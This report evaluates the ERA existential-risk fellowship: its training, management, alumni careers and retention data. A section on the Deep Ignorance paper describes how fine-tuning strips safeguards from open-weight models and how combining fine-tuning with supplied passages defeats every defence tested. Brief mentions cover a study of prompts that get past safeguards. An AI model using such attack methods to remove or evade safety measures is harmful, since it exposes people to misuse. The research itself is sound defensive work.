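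Training in research methods was harder to get right because fellows needed different skills for projects as varied as a mathematical study of AI agents and an analysis of treaties. Futerman and Shiralkar also saw a general lack of training in good methods for existential risk research. ERA held more than 15 workshops in 2025, and its fellows covered a narrower range of subjects after it dropped the other risks. But a fellow decoding a model's hidden states still needs different training from one studying criminal liability, and much of that training has to come from their mentors.

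ERA had planned for fellows to spend more time meeting outside experts as the 2023 programme went on, but this largely failed because many people were away in August and fellows increasingly wanted to concentrate on their research. Visits to other organisations worked better than general networking events. In 2025 ERA held a policy event at the House of Lords and a networking event with a centre at RAND, an American research organisation. It also held its Technical AI Governance Forum in London in mid-August, so a large event is possible during the summer holidays, which a winter run of the fellowship avoids.

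Some fellows thought their managers were too junior. Oscar Delaney, for instance, managed the biosecurity projects in 2023, a year after being a fellow. ERA had first advertised the position as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted different applicants, and it doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. The seven current managers include a former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a researcher with a doctorate in cybersecurity, and two of them are former fellows. The job is still a way into the field. On ERA's careers page, Cameron Tice, who managed technical governance projects, credits the job with the move from applying for fellowships to working full-time in AI safety.

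Unclear expectations also caused trouble. Fellows wanted the schedule earlier and more help setting realistic goals, and some wished their managers had reminded them more often of their original ambitions. One fellow and their manager disagreed about how ambitious the project should be. Another fellow felt that their manager was not very invested, apparently because the two saw the world differently. ERA now tells applicants what forms the final work can take and has a set process for developing projects before the start. That should clarify what fellows have to produce, but fellows and managers still have to discuss between themselves whether they want the same thing from a project.

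Many fellows in 2023 valued the other fellows most. ERA encouraged them to form discussion groups by paying for dinner when the groups met, and people from different subjects joined. ERA now holds weekly community events and has a community associate who looks after fellows' wellbeing. Technical researchers may still share an office with lawyers or former diplomats, but no longer with specialists in climate change or nuclear war.

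## What fellows publish and where they go afterwards

In 2023 ERA set out a theory of change for the fellowship. ERA would recruit promising people, teach them about existential risk and research, introduce them to experts, and let them find out whether a research career suited them, so that more people would enter the field and stay. ERA also wanted fellows to work on their own ideas, hoping they would later start new lines of research instead of following existing ones.

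ERA listed eight assumptions behind this plan and said how confident it was in each.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | ERA's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The field needs this kind of fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; over 600 applicants |
| ERA has the money, staff and facilities | High | Earlier grants and two earlier summers |
| Fellows want to learn | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority beforehand |
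| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Fellows valued networking most in 2022; academic research |
| Projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA chooses a mentor for each fellow |
| Doing a project helps people judge a career | Medium | Fellows valued this in 2022; studies of internships |
| Established researchers and policymakers will take part | Medium | The range of speakers ERA had found |
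| Fellows stay in existential risk research | Low | Personal contact and rough web searches |

ERA was least sure of the assumption that matters most to its goal. Some of the high ratings also have weak support. The more than 600 applications show that people wanted places, but not that the field lacked researchers. Fellows who valued networking may not have collaborated with anyone afterwards. ERA also acknowledged contrary evidence on career choice. A 2004 study by Callanan and Benzing found that students who did internships were more likely to find career-oriented jobs, but no more confident that the jobs suited them.

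ERA also worried that it could count any result as a success. It could claim to have produced a researcher if a fellow went into existential risk research, or to have helped someone discover a poor fit if the fellow left for other useful work. ERA asked readers how it could tell real success from an excuse made afterwards. It named some failures in advance, such as fellows producing little research or leaving the field because the programme had put them off, but published no thresholds for them. It said it had stricter internal targets and would discuss them further in a later evaluation.

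### Published research

Publishing is a secondary aim of the fellowship. Its main purpose is to build a community of people with a shared mission, ERA's founder Nandini Shiralkar says in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*, a Trinity College, Cambridge report on the 2023 cohort. ERA's list of fellows' published work has two items from 2023 and seven from 2024. They include a benchmark for cooperation between language models and a study of the prompts that get past models' safeguards. ERA presents these as highlights, so they can't be used to estimate what share of fellows publish.

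One paper on the list, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), examines how countries could tell whether others were keeping to a treaty on AI. It considers two kinds of violation: building a data centre that the agreement forbids, and training a model without permission, for instance by using more computation than the agreement allows. Wasil, Reed and colleagues identified ten verification methods by reading work on AI verification and on nuclear, biological and other arms agreements, and by interviewing experts informally.

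Countries could use five of the methods without the suspected country's cooperation: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three would require that country to allow inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their location or signal forbidden use.

For each method, Wasil and colleagues gave a precedent and a way to cheat. NVIDIA, for example, once sold graphics cards that could detect when someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and a similar mechanism might report unauthorised AI training. A cheat could alter the chip's built-in software or use older chips without the mechanism. They concluded that no method is foolproof, but that several together could cover one another's gaps. They described their survey of options as neither systematic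 nor comprehensive, and did not test whether any of the methods would catch a determined cheat.

Tom Reed and Jack William Miller, both 2024 fellows, gave ERA as their affiliation on this paper. Its reference list gives access dates of 6 and 9 August 2024, in the sixth week of that summer's programme, and the paper came out the same month. Akash Wasil listed ERA and Georgetown University, but ERA names only Reed and Miller as fellows. The fourth author, Peter Barnett, is on ERA's list of alumni.

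Scher and Thiergart (2024) soon went further in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, working through three example policy goals. They found that many of the best technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also covers the use of AI systems after training, which Wasil and colleagues had left for later work.

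### *Deep Ignorance*

The best-documented technical paper by fellows is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Developers usually add safeguards after training a model, but someone with a copy can often undo them by training it a little more, which is called fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* examines whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

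The researchers first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents whose contents could be used for good or harm. A simple program searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The stricter filter removed every such document, about 8.4% of the main training data. A milder version differed only in the last phase of training, when it used a second model to restore documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

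The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons, chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The standard test was easy to game, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model did not see the options side by side.

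The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) from the forbidden subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could resist. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the leading alternative, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

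Filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the dangerous information they needed. Adding circuit breaking helped, but every defence failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with such passages. Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is a low barrier in computing terms. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training text would be harder, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. They did not measure how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous text, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

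ERA can claim less credit here than for the verification paper. Kyle O'Brien, a fellow in summer 2025, led the filtering and training, and ERA paid part of his support. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, had the original idea. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the attacks. In social-media posts, O'Brien (2025) said in early June that he would study data filtering at ERA, and by 12 August, about six weeks after the fellowship began, the paper was out. Much of the work was probably under way before the fellowship began, because six weeks is very little time to build the filters, train several models, attack them and write up the results.

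On its alumni page, ERA quotes a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, who says the programme had "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy". The fellow explains only the impact on dissemination, which was advice to take the work to leading AI companies. That advice could matter a great deal because developers have to adopt the safeguard, but it is a smaller contribution than making the research possible.

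### Three careers

O'Brien later called the fellowship his "gateway" to working full-time on the safety of artificial general intelligence, although he had already led a project at Microsoft on making models harder to trick into answering harmful requests. His next announced role was research manager at ERA. Other former fellows have also worked for ERA, so some of the jobs alumni find in the field are at ERA itself.

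Claire Dennis joined the 2023 fellowship with more government experience than most fellows. According to her profile on the OECD's AI website, she had been an American diplomat in El Salvador, worked on strategic planning at the United Nations and advised on using AI for climate action. At ERA she co-wrote a report on what the UN could do to govern advanced AI. She then became a Research Scholar at GovAI, and her profile on the Oxford Martin School's website still lists that as her job.

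In a profile on its alumni page, ERA says Dennis now works on AI governance at Microsoft, but in a list further down the page it puts her at GovAI. An older version of the profile ended with the GovAI job, so ERA evidently updated the profile but not the list, and Microsoft is probably her latest employer. Other entries in the list, which are all undated, could also be out of date.

Iyngkarran Kumar spent most of two years at Durham University learning about existential risk from AI before his 2023 fellowship. He took a course, organised a reading group and wrote his dissertation on the internal workings of neural networks. At ERA he modelled how an advanced AI system might carry out cyberattacks. He then became a research assistant at the Transformative Futures Institute.

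Kumar said it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without the fellowship. ERA published the remark in a set of six alumni profiles after the 2023 programme, when he worked at the institute. ERA still prints it, without his name or the job he meant, and now lists him at GovAI. A reader who recognises the quote could easily think he was referring to his GovAI job.

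ERA has misdated at least one other testimonial. It gives the years 2022 and 2024 for a comment about senior researchers' willingness to help, but Trinity College, Cambridge had already attributed the comment to a 2023 fellow, Ram Eirik Glomseth. Some of the original profiles contain more specific evidence. Sarah Weiler, a 2022 fellow who had studied nuclear risk, said that two organisations later invited her to join a project, an opportunity she would have been very unlikely to get without the fellowship. She had since become a data scientist working on conflict risks at the European Commission. Another fellow, Charlie Harrison, was unsure whether to stay in the field.

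ERA warned at the time that the six were not a representative sample, which also weakened the argument it based on them in 2024, when it dropped every subject except AI. ERA's current page lists 27 alumni working on AI risks, out of more than 200 fellows across all its programmes. ERA picked the 27 because they work in the field, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how many others left.

### How many alumni stay in the field

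In 2023, ERA estimated that roughly 80% of earlier fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including community building in the field, and that roughly 60% were doing research directly. The fellowship had ten places in 2021 and 24 in 2022, so these shares would mean about 27 and 20 people. Most alumni were still students, so many had not yet had to choose between a job in the field and one elsewhere. ERA based the estimate on personal contact and what it called rough googling, and planned to collect better data as alumni started work.

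More recently, Christopher Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine were still working in AI safety, but published no separate figure for ERA. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay called it directional.

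The profiles probably make retention look better than it is. Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left for an unrelated job has less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of all alumni, and 80% of those people but only 50% of the rest were still in the field, the true share would be 65%. However, people in sensitive government jobs may keep their profiles sparse, which would make retention look worse than it is.

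Working in the field also covers jobs that people concerned about AI risk may regard as harmful. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to the companies building the most advanced AI, Clay estimated that about 4.5%, or 30 people, worked there outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The reader pointed out that a fellowship could do harm if it moved people into such jobs. Clay did not break the figure down by programme, so it is unclear whether any of the 30 came from ERA.

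### Why some fellows do a second fellowship

Of the 84 ERA alumni in Clay's dataset, 17 did another fellowship afterwards, the highest share of the nine programmes.

| Programme | Alumni in dataset | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
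| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

Subtracting ERA from the totals leaves 55 people out of 563, or 9.8%, so ERA's rate is about twice that of the rest. The rows for all nine programmes add up to 665, more than the stated total, probably because some people attended two of them. Adding up the other eight rows instead gives 10.5%. The gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but ERA's sample of 84 people is small. If they were a random sample of ERA's alumni, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 30%. ERA's rate is also close to those of Talos and Apart, and much of its difference from the average comes from MATS, the largest programme, which has a low rate.

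Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of all alumni went on to another fellowship, because he had chosen programmes he believed could lead straight to a job. A second fellowship costs a funder another stipend and may take a place from someone new. One reader replied that a fellowship provides a few months of pay and mentoring during a career change, and that some people need six months instead of three.

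For ERA, the figures fit the reader's explanation better. Twice as many fellows leave ERA for another fellowship as arrive from one, whereas the numbers should be about equal if fellows were just moving between similar programmes. At MATS, more arrive from another fellowship than leave for one. Another commenter, who had applied to fellowships in the field, regarded MATS and GovAI as generally more senior than ERA.

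Clay also found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, counting both directions. Only eight ERA alumni had done any fellowship beforehand, so if the 13 were different people, at least five must have gone from ERA to GovAI. Catherine Brewer, for example, did an ERA fellowship as an Oxford undergraduate, then spent a summer as a GovAI fellow before the final year of the degree. Brewer could not easily have taken a full-time job before finishing the degree, so the second fellowship did not delay one. ERA now lists Brewer at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is ERA's main funder.

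Fellowships may still duplicate each other. A second one can be a sensible step for the fellow but a poor use of money if a longer first one would have achieved the same thing. The dataset does not show how long people took to find permanent work, or whether those who did two fellowships got better jobs. It also includes people who were still on a fellowship when Clay collected the profiles, and some of them may do another later.

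ERA's own Research Scholars programme extends the fellowship by at least six months. ERA also gives extra money in special cases to people changing careers. A fellow who becomes a scholar may no longer need a second fellowship elsewhere, which would lower ERA's figure in a dataset like Clay's without getting anyone into an outside job sooner. Because ERA chooses the strongest fellows for the programme, their later success would be weak evidence that the extra months helped.

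### What would have happened without ERA

Retention figures alone cannot show how many alumni work in the field because of the fellowship. If 80 out of 100 alumni work in the field, the programme has added ten people if 70 of them would have got there anyway, but 50 if only 30 would have.

A joint survey in summer 2022 asked fellows at CERI and two similar programmes, one at Stanford and one in Switzerland, about their career plans. At the start, fellows on average saw about an 80% chance that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average did not measurably rise by the end. If those predictions were accurate, the programmes could have had a retention rate of about 80% without changing anyone's plans.

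This is only weak evidence that the programmes had no effect. The estimates started so high that they had little room to rise, and the organisers could match first and last answers for just 25 of the 78 fellows. Fellows may also have wanted such a career without knowing how to get one, and the survey did not test whether new contacts and experience improved their chances. The fellowship clearly changed how fellows spent the summer, since many would otherwise have done an internship in another field, studied or done research alone, or done nothing for their career.

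Some fellows say that ERA helped them enter the field sooner. Aris Richardson, a 2023 fellow whom ERA now lists at the RAND Corporation, said ERA had fast-tracked a move into AI governance. A retention rate doesn't capture this effect if the person would have entered the field a year later anyway. But fellows can only guess what they would have done otherwise, and grateful fellows are more likely to give ERA a testimonial.

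In July 2023, nandini listed an impact evaluation among the posts that ERA intended to publish by the end of September. When ERA published the last post in that series, the alumni profiles, it said that it was doing the evaluation internally and might publish it in the future. No public version seems to have appeared. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*, which collects posts about the organisation, does not include one, but it also omits the theory of change, so this is only weak evidence that no evaluation was published. ERA later advertised for a programme manager whose duties included developing ways to measure impact.

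Of the people ERA interviewed in 2023, 31 became fellows and up to 49 did not. ERA could compare the two groups' jobs several years later, concentrating on people who had scored close to the cutoff, since the accepted group was stronger on average. With groups this small, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be chance, and including only people near the cutoff would make the groups even smaller. ERA would therefore have to combine several cohorts. It would also have to ask people it had turned down about their careers.
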